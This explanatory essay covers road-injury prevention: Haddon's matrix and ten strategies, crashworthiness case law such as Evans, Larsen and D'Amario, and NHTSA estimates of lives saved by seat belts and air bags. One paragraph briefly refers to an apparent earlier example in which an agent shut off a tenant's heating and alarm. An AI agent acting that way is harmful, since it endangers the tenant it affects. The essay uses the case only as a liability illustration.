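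In 1966, a 67-year-old man drives home drunk at midnight. His tyres lose their grip on a bend in a country road, and the car slides off at 40 miles an hour and hits a tree. His chest strikes the steering column. A farmer finds him 40 minutes later, and he dies in the ambulance.

| Phase | Driver | Car | Road and surroundings | Laws and services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-crash | He has drunk five whiskies; another guest could have driven him | The tyres are worn; new ones might have gripped | The bend has no sign or light; either might have made him slow down | Police rarely check drivers for drink; regular checks might have deterred him |
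| Crash | He has left his shoulder belt undone; it would have held him back | The steering column is rigid; a collapsible one would have softened the blow | A tree stands six feet from the road; a guard rail could have kept the car away from it | No law requires him to wear a belt; such a law might have changed his habits |
| Post-crash | He has a weak heart; earlier treatment might have helped him survive | The door jams; a stronger frame would have let the farmer reach him | The hospital is 35 miles away; a nearer emergency unit would have saved time | The ambulance crew has no first-aid training; the county could have required it |

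The summary "drunk driver, ran off road" would be accurate but cover only one cell. A sober driver would probably have got home, but the drunk driver might have survived with a collapsible steering column or a guard rail in front of the tree.

People who fill in the table have to make an arbitrary choice about whether the crash starts when the tyres slip, when the car leaves the road or when it hits the tree. If it starts at the tree, the guard rail moves up a row to the pre-crash phase. A measure belongs to the phase in which it takes effect, so a collapsible steering column is a crash-phase measure even though a factory fitted it years earlier.

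The columns are not always clear either. Iowa DOT lists the speed of travel under the vehicle, although the driver chooses it, and speed limits under the social environment. It puts the decision to wear a belt in the pre-crash phase but the belt's effect in the crash phase. These ambiguities don't matter much when people use the table to find possible changes, but it would be a mistake to treat the number of entries in each column as a share of responsibility.

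### Ten ways to reduce harm

Haddon also developed a list of ten strategies, which he considered in many respects more satisfactory than the matrix. He began it in 1962 and published the mature version in 1970 as "On the Escape of Tigers". At first the list covered only energy hazards, but by 1980 he had extended it to hazards of every kind, including oil spills and governments that wage war. Here are the ten strategies in plain words, each with a road example.

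1. **Don't create the hazard.** A city builds a railway, and some commuters never drive.
2. **Create less of it.** Drivers go more slowly. A car at 30 miles an hour has a quarter of the energy it has at 60.
3. **Stop it from getting loose.** A parking brake keeps a car from rolling down a hill.
4. **Release it more slowly or spread it out.** Brakes let a car lose its energy over many yards.
5. **Keep people away from it, in space or time.** Pedestrians cross on a footbridge, or lorries use a road only at night.
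6. **Put a barrier in between.** A rail divides the two directions of traffic.
7. **Make the hazard less harmful.** Engineers replace a rigid roadside pole with one that breaks away.
8. **Make people harder to hurt.** Doctors treat osteoporosis, so an older passenger's bones are less likely to break.
9. **Start limiting the damage at once.** Rescuers free a trapped driver and stop the bleeding.
10. **Repair and rehabilitate.** Surgeons reset a broken leg, and the patient learns to walk on it again.

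The categories overlap. A padded dashboard, for example, both slows the release of energy and makes the surface less harmful. The overlap matters little because the list is meant to suggest options. Its main advantage is that it gives someone who has thought only of warning drivers nine or so other kinds of remedy to consider. In *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, Runyan and Baker (2009) single out the first strategy because it makes people ask whether a dangerous product has to exist at all, and they give all-terrain vehicles and some handguns as examples.

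### Why Haddon preferred passive protection

In the early 1960s Haddon began to sort safety measures by how much the people they protect have to do. *Active protection* requires a person to do something, like fastening a belt, while *passive protection*, such as an air bag, works without any effort. Many measures fall between the two. Haddon argued that public health agencies had consistently done better with measures that did not depend on the public's continued cooperation.

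Haddon's best example was electrical safety. Insulation, fuses and circuit breakers protect people who know nothing about electricity and never think about it. Yet many people still assumed that the way to prevent injuries from cars and bullets was to change somebody's behaviour. Haddon compared this with fighting polio by closing swimming pools. A vaccine works later, after the virus has reached the child, and doesn't require the family to keep changing what it does.

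Studies of seat belts in the early 1970s supported Haddon. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, which he wrote with the injury researcher Susan Baker in 1974, describes a test in a town with two television cables. Viewers on one cable saw professionally made advertisements for seat belts many times, but their belt use did not rise. A similar nationwide campaign would have cost about $7 million. A buzzer and warning light in 1972 cars also had no substantial effect, because most people found ways around them. In 1974 manufacturers fitted a lock that kept the engine from starting until people in the front seats had operated their belts. About half the drivers of these cars wore belts, compared with a quarter of drivers in cars without the lock.

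The results for the lock show that a device can change behaviour a good deal when advertising can't, but about half the drivers resisted even the lock. Baker and Haddon preferred air bags, which protect a drunk or forgetful driver as well as a careful one. They also liked that air bags and guard rails work whatever started the crash, whether it was ice, a burst tyre or a suicidal driver.

By 1980 the federal government and the car companies had been fighting over compulsory passive protection for more than 12 years, and Haddon had taken a side throughout. He accused manufacturers of stressing individual responsibility to avoid their own. But he did not rule out measures aimed at individuals, and thought officials should judge them like any others, by how much harm they prevent. Passive protection also has drawbacks that the word "passive" can obscure. Someone still has to design it, pay for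 it and keep it working, and people who would rather not have it usually get no choice.

### Choosing between the options

A completed matrix lists actions that someone could take. Haddon said it gave no "formula or guide for action in specific cases". The table above doesn't show whether the county should train ambulance crews or put up a guard rail first.

*Reducing Injuries and Their Results* warns against starting with the biggest cause. Among drivers who apparently caused the crashes that killed them, between half and three-quarters had been drinking, but a campaign against drinking might not save the most lives, because it might not work. Baker and Haddon also rejected the saying that a measure is worth it "if it saves just one life", because the same money spent elsewhere might save two.

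The matrix also doesn't assign blame. The man's drinking and the rigid steering column appear in the same table, and nothing in it indicates whether he or the manufacturer behaved worse. Haddon called the lack of crash protection in new cars one of the century's great health scandals, but he needed a moral argument to reach that judgement, based on what the companies knew and could have done. The matrix is only a tool for working out how to prevent the next injury. As Nader had argued, prevention often doesn't require a full account of causes. Pasteurising milk, for example, protects people even if nobody knows which germs were in it.

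In 1998, Carol Runyan, an injury researcher at the University of North Carolina, proposed a way to choose among the options in the matrix. She added a third dimension for the values that people want to apply to each option. She suggested considering how well a measure works, what it costs and who pays, how far it limits anyone's freedom, whether it is fair, whether it stigmatises people, whether the community wants it, and whether it is feasible. Fairness can mean treating everyone the same or giving more help to people at greater risk. She advised leaving feasibility until last, because people who consider it too early may reject good ideas.

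A group using her method agrees on its values, decides how much each should count, gathers evidence on every option and then compares them, either in words or with scores. Suppose the county gives a guard rail at the bend 6 out of 10 for effect, 4 for cost, 10 for freedom and 8 for fairness, where a higher score is better. It gives roadside breath tests 8, 6, 3 and 5 on the same values. If all four values count equally, the rail averages 7 and breath tests average 5.5. If effect makes up 70% of the total and the others 10% each, breath tests come out ahead, with 7 to the rail's 6.4.

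The county has the same evidence in both cases, and only its priorities have changed. Runyan's method therefore can't settle a disagreement about values, but people who use it have to state what they disagree about. The scores may also be less reliable than they look, because researchers can measure deaths and costs, but a score for freedom is usually somebody's judgement.

### Does the matrix improve decisions?

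Researchers have used the matrix widely, but there is little evidence that it leads people to better decisions. Most use it to sort information or generate ideas. Vriend, Gouttebarge and colleagues (2017), in *Intervention Strategies Used in Sport Injury Prevention Studies*, sorted 155 studies into a 20-cell version of the matrix. Of these, 55% tested measures that required athletes to change their behaviour, and only 14 studies looked at rules and regulations. Sorting studies this way is useful for finding what researchers have neglected, but it can't show that work on the neglected cells would prevent more injuries.

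People can also fill in the whole table but choose measures from only a small part of it. *Cost-effectiveness of strategies to prevent road traffic injuries*, a study of Africa and Asia for a World Health Organization project, used the matrix to identify risk factors. It then evaluated 13 measures or combinations, mostly aimed at human behaviour before a crash, because those had robust evidence behind them. That was a sensible reason, but it meant that the shortlist depended on what had already been well studied. *Pedestrian Safety Among High School Runners* describes a similar exercise with runners hit by cars, in which the researchers looked for remedies only among the runners and the social environment before the crash, which left out the shape of the car.

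PSQH's *Using Haddon’s Matrix in an Aggregate Review of Falls* comes closer to a trial. Its author found no earlier article that used the matrix to investigate patients' falls, so they tried it in the annual review of falls on one hospital floor. A single review with no comparison cannot show whether staff would have chosen worse measures without the matrix.

Researchers disagree about how to describe the matrix. *Social Determinants of Health and Injury Among Children* calls it a "validated model", while *Preventing Overdoses Involving Stimulants*, a plan for a study that uses a version of Runyan's third dimension, calls it a "heuristic", or rule of thumb. The second description fits the evidence better. To test the matrix properly, researchers would need to give several teams the same incidents, let only half the teams use the matrix, and compare the measures the teams chose and the injuries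 those measures prevented.

The success of particular safety features is weak evidence for the matrix. Padded dashboards and stronger door latches were on the government's list in 1965, and Haddon first published a version of the matrix in 1968. The CDC credits the standards that followed to his wider approach of managing energy and combining several kinds of measure, which is plausible because he oversaw the first ones. But Cornell's crash investigators had already identified many of the dangerous parts of a car by recording what had injured people.

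## When must a manufacturer design for crashes it did not cause?

Haddon's matrix does not specify who should pay for an injury, and American courts had to decide. Since *MacPherson v. Buick* in 1916, they had held car companies liable when a carelessly made part, such as a wheel that collapsed, caused an accident. Later plaintiffs claimed that a car's design had made their injuries worse, even though the car had not caused the crash.

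According to *"Intended Use" and the Unsafe Automobile* (1968), a note in the *Maryland Law Review*, nobody had won a design claim of this kind on appeal before 1968. One failed claim, *Hatch v. Ford* (1958), resembled the invented case of the steel ornament. A child ran into the front of a parked car, and a sharp ornament on the bonnet made his injuries worse. A California court ruled that Ford owed him no duty because the company did not have to anticipate such an accident in the normal use of a car.

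### Evans and the purpose of a car

Roy Evans was driving a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon across a junction when another car hit it from the left. The side of the station wagon collapsed onto him and killed him. General Motors had built it on an X-shaped frame, with no steel rails along the sides. Barbara Evans, acting for his estate, argued that the company should have foreseen side impacts and that rails would have protected him better.

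In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one that the plaintiff's claim should not go to trial. General Motors accepted that it had to make cars reasonably fit for their purpose and free of hidden dangers. The majority held that a car's "intended purpose" does not include collisions, even if the manufacturer can foresee them. They noted that the company also knew people sometimes drive into water, but nobody expected it to fit cars with pontoons. In their view, it had no duty to make a car "accident-proof or fool-proof", or to make it safer where the danger was obvious. They said that cars that were safe to collide in might be desirable, but that requiring them was a job for the legislature.

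The pontoon example shows that a company cannot have a duty to guard against everything it can foresee, but not that side rails were an equally unreasonable demand. Side impacts are common, and General Motors already sold cars with rails. Judge Roger Kiley, who dissented, pointed to an advertisement for the company's 1959 Oldsmobile, which promised that steel side rails gave "added protection" against such impacts. The danger was also not obvious, since few buyers know what frame is under a car.

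Kiley wanted the court to decide the case in light of "traffic realities", which included more than 45,000 deaths a year. He thought a manufacturer owed buyers reasonable protection in accidents they could expect but not avoid "despite careful use". He agreed that safety standards were normally a matter for legislators, and the Senate was then considering some. But the court could not use future standards to decide whether this family could present its evidence now.

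He was not proposing that the family should win. Barbara Evans had not claimed that a different frame would certainly have saved her husband's life, and a jury might have found that it would not have. According to Hoenig and Werber's *Automobile "Crashworthiness"* (1971), she alleged in a separate lawsuit against the other driver that his car had been going 70 to 75 miles an hour.

### Larsen and the certainty of crashes

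In February 1964, Erling Larsen had a head-on collision in Michigan while driving a borrowed 1963 Corvair. The impact on the car's left front corner drove the steering mechanism back into his head. The Corvair's solid steering shaft ran unbroken from 2.7 inches in front of the front tyres to directly in front of the driver. Larsen said other cars had designs that kept the shaft from moving back so far. General Motors replied that it had "no duty whatsoever" to make a car safe to occupy in a collision, and a trial judge ruled in its favour without a trial.

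A second federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, reversed that ruling in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). The judges started from the same rule as the court in *Evans*, that a car must be fit for its intended use. But they pointed out that nobody can use a car on public roads without some risk of a crash. They cited an estimate, which Haddon and Goddard had also published, that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time in an accident that injures or kills someone. A company that knew this could not say that it never intended its cars to crash.

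The Eighth Circuit held that collisions "with or without fault of the user" were foreseeable and "statistically inevitable". Kiley had spoken only of accidents that a careful driver could not avoid. Under the court's rule, a manufacturer must also consider drivers who look away or speed.

The judges saw no good reason to treat bad design more leniently than bad workmanship. In 1959 the same court had recognised that Ford owed a duty of care to a passenger who lost the sight of one eye when sudden braking threw him against an ashtray with a jagged edge, even though the ashtray had not made the driver brake.

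The new duty was limited to reasonable care, given what engineers knew how to do at the time. The manufacturer did not have to build an accident-proof or fool-proof car "or even one that floats on water", so the duty did not require pontoons. The court endorsed deciding what was reasonable by weighing the likelihood and gravity of the harm against the burden of preventing it. Drivers still had to accept the normal risks of driving, and a manufacturer whose design had not caused the crash would pay only for the injury that the design had added.

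General Motors had won before trial, so the Eighth Circuit had to assume that Larsen's account of the steering shaft was true. It sent the case back so that he could try to prove it, and did not itself find that the Corvair was dangerous.

### How other courts chose

At first, most courts followed *Evans*. In *Walton v. Chrysler* (1969), a car hit the plaintiff's Valiant from behind and his seat collapsed. Mississippi's supreme court held that he had no claim even if the seat was defective, because the defect had not caused the collision. A Wisconsin judge told the buyer of a small Volkswagen that he must have known he would "come off second best" against a heavier vehicle. Hoenig and Werber collected many such rulings, some unpublished, to show that courts had rejected the new duty to design for crashes much more often than people thought.

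South Carolina's supreme court took the other side in *Mickle v. Blackmon* (1969). A collision had thrown a passenger against a gear lever. Its knob shattered, and the lever impaled her and left her permanently paralysed. Years of sunlight had weakened the knob, which would have lasted if the maker had coloured it black with carbon. The court saw no reason to excuse car makers from the ordinary rule that someone who knows of a risk must take care in proportion to it.

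Opinion then changed quickly, as Haase (1975) describes in *Automobile Crashworthiness*. New York's highest court adopted the *Larsen* rule in 1973. In Maryland, an appeals court chose *Evans* in 1974, and the state's highest court chose *Larsen* three months later. Haase complained that judges often counted earlier decisions instead of weighing the arguments. In 1977 the Seventh Circuit overruled *Evans* itself. According to Hoenig (1981), in *Resolution of "Crashworthiness" Design Claims*, some of its judges objected that the ruling had little basis in the decisions of Indiana's courts, whose law the Seventh Circuit was supposed to apply.

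### Legislators, juries and hindsight

The judges who followed *Evans* often said that car design was a matter for legislators. The Mississippi court asked how judges could "police the industry", and a year later it warned that manufacturers might have to build fifty versions of each car, one for each state. General Motors similarly argued in *Larsen* that safety standards should come from the 1966 vehicle safety Act. But under the Act, meeting a federal standard does not exempt a company from liability under the common law, the law that judges develop case by case. Congress therefore expected the courts to go on hearing these claims, and the Eighth Circuit treated the federal standards as a minimum.

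That answers the objection about authority, but juries may still be bad at judging designs. Haase summarises law professor James Henderson's argument that a design choice involves many connected trade-offs, which a court can't weigh properly one lawsuit at a time. In Hoenig's examples, some plaintiffs claimed that a seat should have stayed rigid in a crash, and others that it should have given way. Plaintiffs also disagreed about whether windscreens should pop out or stay in.

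A stronger car can also be more dangerous to other people. Hoenig cites a Columbia University study of experimental safety cars. The lightest weighed 4,900 pounds, when the average car weighed about 3,000. The researchers expected these cars to protect their own occupants but increase the country's death toll for several years.

Hindsight makes the problem worse, because jurors hear about only the crash that happened, while an engineer has to prepare for thousands of possible ones. In *Self v. General Motors* (1974), a car going 65 to 85 miles an hour hit a stopped station wagon, whose fuel tank burst and caught fire. The injured person blamed the tank's position. A California court admitted that a lawsuit is "a poor way to design a motor vehicle", because it concentrates on one feature and ignores the rest, but still thought the jury could decide.

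Nader and his co-author Page replied that juries regularly judge the work of experts in other fields. Judges can also stop weak claims. In *Friedrich v. Anderson* (1974), a man's eye had struck a gear knob about half an inch wide. Chrysler had doubled the knob's width halfway through the same model year, and its engineers knew of no other injury from such a knob. The Nebraska Supreme Court accepted that manufacturers must expect collisions, but held that a judge may rule for the manufacturer without a trial if the undisputed evidence could not show an unreasonable risk.

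The hindsight objection is strongest when a design change that helps in one kind of crash hurts in another, as a heavier frame may. It is much weaker for the South Carolina knob, because adding carbon to the plastic would not have made any other crash worse.

### Should a company sell a car that can do 115?

Philip Schemel was in a car travelling at a lawful 55 miles an hour when a 1960 Chevrolet Impala hit it from behind at about 115. He settled with the insurer of the Impala's driver, Michael Bigham, and then sued General Motors. He argued that such a high speed served no useful purpose, that the company should have known somebody would drive that fast, and that its advertising encouraged irresponsible people to do so.

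The plaintiff lost in *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* (1967), which the Seventh Circuit decided ten years before it gave up the *Evans* rule. The majority held that a manufacturer's duty covers lawful use of its product and does not extend to "grossly careless misuse" by reckless drivers. It added that the danger of speeding is obvious to everyone. The majority again left safety standards to the legislature, and held that General Motors had no duty to conceal the car's power in its advertisements.

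Judge Walter Cummings agreed with the result because he felt bound by *Evans*. He called the advertisements "reprehensible", but Schemel had not alleged that they caused Bigham to speed, or even that Bigham had read them.

Kiley dissented again. General Motors had told the court that the extra power helped drivers to overtake and reduced strain on the engine, so it had added the power on purpose and could hardly call its use unintended. Forty-four states had a top speed limit of 70 miles per hour or less. Kiley thought a jury should weigh the benefits of the power against the harm, and consider whether the company should have fitted a governor. He also rejected the argument about obvious danger because Schemel, unlike a driver who chooses to speed, could have done almost nothing about a car coming up behind him at twice his speed.

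The physics also supported Schemel's case. A governor set at 70 miles an hour would have cut the Impala's closing speed on his car from 60 miles an hour to 15, and the energy of the impact to one-sixteenth of what it was.

Schemel still asked for much more than the plaintiffs in *Evans* and *Larsen* had. Side rails and a safer steering shaft limit the harm in a crash without reducing what the car can do. Schemel wanted General Motors to take a capability away from every buyer because some would abuse it, which Cincinnati's voters had refused to accept in 1923. And since the Impala's speed had helped to cause the crash, he could ask the company to pay for all of his injuries, not just those that the car's design had added.

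A court could therefore accept the *Larsen* rule and still reject Schemel's claim. But one of the majority's reasons, that a manufacturer may ignore reckless driving altogether, does not fit well with a rule that requires manufacturers to expect collisions that are the driver's fault. The better reason for rejecting the claim is that fast cars have some lawful benefits, and a legislature can set one limit for all manufacturers.

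The tenant in the heating case could make either kind of claim. She could argue that the agent should have left her alarm on when it shut off the heating, which resembles Larsen's claim about the steering shaft. Or she could argue that nobody should sell an agent that can shut off a tenant's heating. Removing that ability would have prevented the incident, but it would also take a useful function away from every landlord who uses it properly.

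### Working out the enhanced injury

Suppose a crash costs someone $100,000 in injuries, and the same crash in a reasonably designed car would have cost $30,000. The other $70,000 is the *enhanced injury*, the most the manufacturer can owe.

Lawyers often call these "second collision" cases, but the name can mislead. People hit the inside of well-designed cars too, and some of the $30,000 may come from those impacts. A fire after a crash can also worsen an injury without any second collision. The legal issue is the difference between what happened and what would have happened in a better car.

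That difference can be hard to prove. Hoenig notes that the injured person has to show what the alternative design would have done, and nobody can repeat the crash to find out. If the manufacturer's expert persuades the jury that a better car would have reduced the loss only to $80,000, the manufacturer owes $20,000 instead of $70,000. Some crashes are so violent that the victim would have died even in the better car, and then the manufacturer may owe nothing for the death.

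In *Larsen*, General Motors objected that it was hard to separate the injuries caused by a car's design from those the crash would have caused anyway. The judges replied that this was no reason to deny an injured person any compensation. Juries already divided damages between careless parties, and when the government took part of someone's land, they estimated its value before and after. The land comparison is imperfect, because jurors can look at the prices of similar land but have to imagine the same crash in a better car. Crash tests and injury records like Cornell's make that estimate less of a guess.

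### Should the driver's fault reduce the $70,000?

Suppose the driver was drunk, and a jury thinks he deserves 60% of the blame for the enhanced injury and the manufacturer 40%. Under one approach, the manufacturer pays 40% of the $70,000, or $28,000. Under the other, it pays the full $70,000, because the $30,000 already accounts for the crash the driver caused.

The Florida Supreme Court's *Karen D'Amario v. Ford Motor Company* (2001) decided two cases of this kind together. Clifford Harris, aged 15, was a passenger in a Ford when a friend of the same age, drunk and speeding, drove it into a tree. The car caught fire, and Harris lost three limbs. His lawyers said a faulty switch had let the fuel pump keep running, while Ford blamed burning oil from a pan that burst in the crash. In the other case, a drunk driver crossed the centre line and hit Maria Nash as she drove her two children to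 church. She died after her head struck the post beside the windscreen, and her estate blamed a defective seat belt in her Chevrolet.

Both juries heard a lot about alcohol, and both found for the manufacturer. Ford's lawyer told one jury that alcohol and "slamming into a pine tree" had caused the boy's injuries. The court ordered new trials. It held that jurors should ordinarily ignore who caused the first crash, and ask only whether the car had a defect and what injuries the defect had added.

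The judges compared a car maker with a doctor. In an earlier Florida case, a man died in hospital after trying to kill himself, and the court did not let the hospital use his suicide attempt to reduce its liability for careless treatment. People need crash protection because drivers make mistakes, just as they need hospitals because they are already hurt. The judges feared that if the driver's fault counted, a manufacturer could avoid responsibility in the situations it was supposed to design for.

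The comparison is imperfect because a doctor treats an injury that already exists, whereas a crash and its second collision happen almost together, so their effects are harder to separate. The court still allowed a manufacturer to raise the injured person's fault if that fault had contributed to the enhanced injury itself, as it presumably would if a driver had cut out his own seat belt.

Most states that had considered the matter took the other approach. In *Meekins v. Ford* (1997), a Delaware judge reasoned that a driver who causes a crash is a cause of every injury that follows, including those a defect makes worse. The judge also thought the law should encourage people to drive carefully and companies to design carefully. Florida's chief justice, Charles Wells, agreed with the Delaware judge and dissented in part. He thought a trial judge could exclude evidence of drunkenness if it would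 distract the jury.

Florida's legislature overruled *D'Amario* in 2011 and made the change retroactive. The current law, in the Florida Senate's *Comparative fault* (2026), requires jurors in enhanced injury cases to consider the fault of everyone who contributed to the accident. Each party pays only for its own percentage of fault. The legislature called the old rule "inequitable and unfair". *The Importance of D'Amario v. Ford and How it Protects Florida's Consumers* (2011), published in the state bar's journal that April, warned that ending the rule would harm crash victims and consumers. In 2023 the legislature also barred people who are more than 50% at fault for their own harm from recovering anything.

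The table shows how much of the $70,000 the manufacturer would owe in Florida if the driver is 60% at fault.

| Rule | If a passenger is hurt | If the driver is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| *D'Amario* (2001) | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| 2011 statute | $28,000 | $28,000 |
| 2011 statute with the 2023 change | $28,000 | $0 |

The Delaware judge was right that the drunk driver is a cause of the whole $100,000, but it doesn't follow that the manufacturer should pay a passenger less. A passenger like Harris would have to seek the other $42,000 from the driver, along with the first $30,000, and a teenage driver or his estate may have no money. Reducing the award is easier to defend when the drunk driver is suing, because the loss then falls on someone who helped cause it. The 2011 statute reduces the manufacturer's share in both cases.

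The reduction also weakens the manufacturer's reason to improve the car. Suppose one car in 2,000 will have a crash like this, and a $20 part would prevent the $70,000 of enhanced injury. The part prevents an average of $35 of harm per car, so it is worth fitting, and a company that expects to pay the full amount will fit it. A company that expects to pay only $28,000 per crash would spend $20 per car to save $14, so it may leave the part out. Drivers already have strong reasons to avoid a crash, since they can lose their licence, their freedom or their life.

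## Did safer cars or safer drivers save more lives?

About 28,200 people died in American cars and light trucks in 1960. About 21,700 died in 2012, although people drove four times as far, so the risk of death per mile had fallen by 81%. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) estimates how much of that fall came from the vehicles. Kahane wrote it for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which runs the safety programmes Congress began in 1966.

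Kahane concluded that better vehicles had cut the risk by 56%, and that all other changes combined, including roads, medicine, drink-driving laws and who drives, had cut it by 57%. The two effects multiply, so if the risk started at 100, vehicles brought it down to 44 and the other changes brought it from 44 to 19.

That looks like a draw. But Kahane counted seat belts as vehicle technology, and a belt does nothing until someone fastens it.

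### Counting people who did not die

Researchers have to estimate how many lives a safety feature, such as a steering column, saved. Since 1975, NHTSA has compared deaths in vehicles built just before and just after manufacturers added a feature, and it has published 82 such evaluations. Kahane applied the results to the federal census of fatal crashes. For each death, he noted which features the vehicle had and estimated how many more people would have died without them.

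Kahane gives the example of 1,000 drivers who die in frontal crashes in cars with 1960 equipment. A steering column that absorbs energy would cut those deaths by 12.1%, to 879. Lap-and-shoulder belts would cut the remainder by 42%, to 510, and air bags would cut that by 25.3%, to 381. Kahane started from recorded deaths and ran this calculation backwards, so 381 deaths in modern cars imply that the three features saved 619 people.

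How much credit each feature gets depends on the order in which they are counted. In the example, the column gets 121 lives and the belt 369. If the belt were counted first and were just as effective as before, it would get 420 and the column 70, but the total would still be 619.

| Published | Period | Estimated lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1960–2002 | 328,551 |
| 2015 | 1960–2012 | 613,501 |
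| 2024 | 1968–2019 | More than 860,000 |

The second total is much larger mainly because it covers ten more years. Kahane estimates that vehicle technology saved 281,042 people in those years. The newest total comes from NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*.

These figures are less exact than they look. Jensen, a journalist, quotes NHTSA's statement that no database could produce "exact lives saved counts". According to ISHN's *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths*, the injury researcher Leon Robertson put the number of lives saved in the millions, but he also credited drink-driving laws and stricter licensing for teenagers. Kahane's method assumes that people would have driven as far, and in the same way, in more dangerous cars.

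NHTSA was also evaluating its own rules, but the benefits exceed the costs by so much that a large error would not reverse the result. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) puts the cost of the safety features at about $1 trillion over 52 years, including the fuel needed to carry their extra weight. The features saved $3.7 trillion in medical care, lost work, property damage and similar costs. The total benefit was $17.3 trillion, including the estimated value of the lives and health saved.

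Manufacturers also saved lives by fitting some safety features before the government required them, or in more vehicles than it required. Of the roughly 40,100 lives that safety features saved in 2019, Simons and colleagues attribute about 12,400 to these voluntary installations. According to IIHS, the insurers' research institute that Haddon once led, crash-test ratings also helped by giving companies a reason to go beyond the federal standards.

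### Are seat belts safer cars or safer drivers?

Seat belts account for more than half of the estimated lives saved. They account for 168,542 of the 328,551 lives in the first estimate (SWOV, *More than 300,000 lives have been saved, thanks to vehicle safety technologies*) and 329,715 of the 613,501 in the second (The Regulatory Review, *Safety Standards Make an Impact*, 2015).

Kahane's breakdown for 2012 shows how far belts were ahead of everything else.

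| Technology | Estimated lives saved in 2012 |
|---|---|
| Seat belts | 15,485 |
| Frontal air bags | 2,930 |
| Energy-absorbing steering assemblies | 2,407 |
| Side-impact protection | 1,512 |
| Electronic stability control | 1,362 |
| Safer interiors | 1,350 |
| Stronger door locks | 1,127 |
| All others | About 1,450 |
| Total | 27,621 |

NHTSA's official figure for belts that year is lower, at 12,174. It covers only the additional deaths that would have occurred if nobody had buckled up but the cars had stayed the same.

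The timing also shows how much depended on what people in the cars did. Vehicle safety usually improves slowly, because old cars stay on the road for years. Kahane found only one abrupt change, between 1984 and 1988, when the number of lives saved each year rose from about 4,800 to 11,300. States had begun to require people to wear belts, and millions started to fasten belts that were already in their cars.

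Car design saved nearly all the people in these estimates if belts count as design, but drivers and passengers saved more than half of them if belts count as driver behaviour. Neither choice is quite right, because a law could not have made people wear belts that their cars did not have, and the belts in the cars saved few people until laws made wearing them normal.

### The fight over air bags

Federal standards required seat belts in new cars from 1968, but most people didn't wear them. In 1969 the government proposed requiring passive protection, which works without any effort from the occupant. Manufacturers resisted, and the rule was delayed and changed for years. One version led to the engine lock on 1974 cars, which drivers hated so much that Congress banned the government in 1974 from requiring it.

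In 1977 the Secretary of Transportation, Brock Adams, ordered manufacturers to fit either air bags or belts that fastened automatically, starting with some 1982 models. NHTSA cancelled the order in October 1981, under President Reagan. It explained that companies now planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars. Owners could detach most of these belts and leave them detached, so the agency doubted the rule would do much good.

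The insurance company State Farm challenged the cancellation, and the Supreme Court ruled on it in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). All nine justices agreed that the agency had acted arbitrarily, because it had not discussed requiring air bags, which would have avoided the problem of detachable belts. Five justices also thought it had dismissed the belts too quickly. An automatic belt stays on unless someone detaches it, so it could protect people who forget to fasten an ordinary one.

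Justice Byron White wrote for the Court that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". The Court required the agency to reconsider its decision and give proper reasons, but it did not order anyone to fit airbags.

In July 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation, ordered automatic protection in all new cars by the 1990 model year, unless states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate belt laws first. This gave car companies a strong reason to campaign for belt laws. New York passed the first one that year, according to ABC 17 News, and most states followed. Many of the laws were too weak to meet Dole's conditions, so the country got both belt laws and automatic protection. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring air bags in all new cars by the 1998 model year.

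About 14% of Americans in front seats wore seat belts in the early 1980s. By 2025, 91.3% did, according to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026).

Air bags saved fewer people than their supporters had hoped. The Supreme Court cited a government estimate that passive protection, which works without any action by the occupant, could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. That is roughly four times what Kahane credits to frontal air bags in 2012. The comparison is a little unfair to air bags, because the earlier estimate assumed that most people would not be wearing belts. Early air bags also killed nearly 300 people, many of them children. Engineers had designed the bags to stop an unbelted adult man, so they inflated with enough force to kill someone small or sitting too close. These early bags made the front seat more dangerous for some people until manufacturers redesigned them.

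### Do protected drivers take more risks?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that the new standards had not reduced road deaths. He thought drivers balance the risk of a crash against what they gain from driving fast or less attentively, so they would take more risks if crashes became less dangerous to them.

If a safer car cuts a driver's chance of dying in any given crash by 20%, but the driver then has 25% more crashes, the driver's overall chance of dying on the road stays the same, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Pedestrians would be worse off, because cars would hit more of them and a padded dashboard doesn't protect them.

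To test this, Peltzman used data from 1947 to 1965 to model how the death rate varied with income, alcohol, speed, the number of young drivers and other factors. He then predicted the death rate for 1966 to 1972 without regulation. The actual rate was about the same as his prediction, although engineering studies implied that it should have been well below. He also found signs that fewer car occupants and more pedestrians had died.

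The results of a model like this depend heavily on its inputs, and seven years is a short test when most cars on the road are still old ones. Robertson objected in 1977 that Peltzman had mixed regulated cars with trucks and motorcycles, which the standards did not cover. In a 1984 study, Robert Crandall and John Graham found some evidence that drivers took more risks, but not enough extra risk to cancel the benefits.

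Adrian Lund and Paul Zador (1984), in *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking*, directly observed drivers in Newfoundland before and after a belt law, and compared them with drivers in Nova Scotia, where the law had not changed. They looked at speed, the distance to the car in front, and how people behaved at yellow lights and left turns. Belt use rose sharply in Newfoundland, but drivers there did not take more risks.

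*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, 2003), which compared American states, also found no significant sign of riskier driving. But it found that belt use saved fewer lives than NHTSA's figures implied, perhaps because the people most likely to crash are the last to buckle up. In 2024 only about 9% of people in front seats went without a belt in daylight, yet unbelted people made up 48% of the vehicle occupants killed whose belt use was known, according to NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*. This implies that unbelted people were roughly ten times as likely to die. A belt cuts the risk of dying in a crash by about 45%, which would make them less than twice as likely to die, so most of the difference probably comes from how and when they drive.

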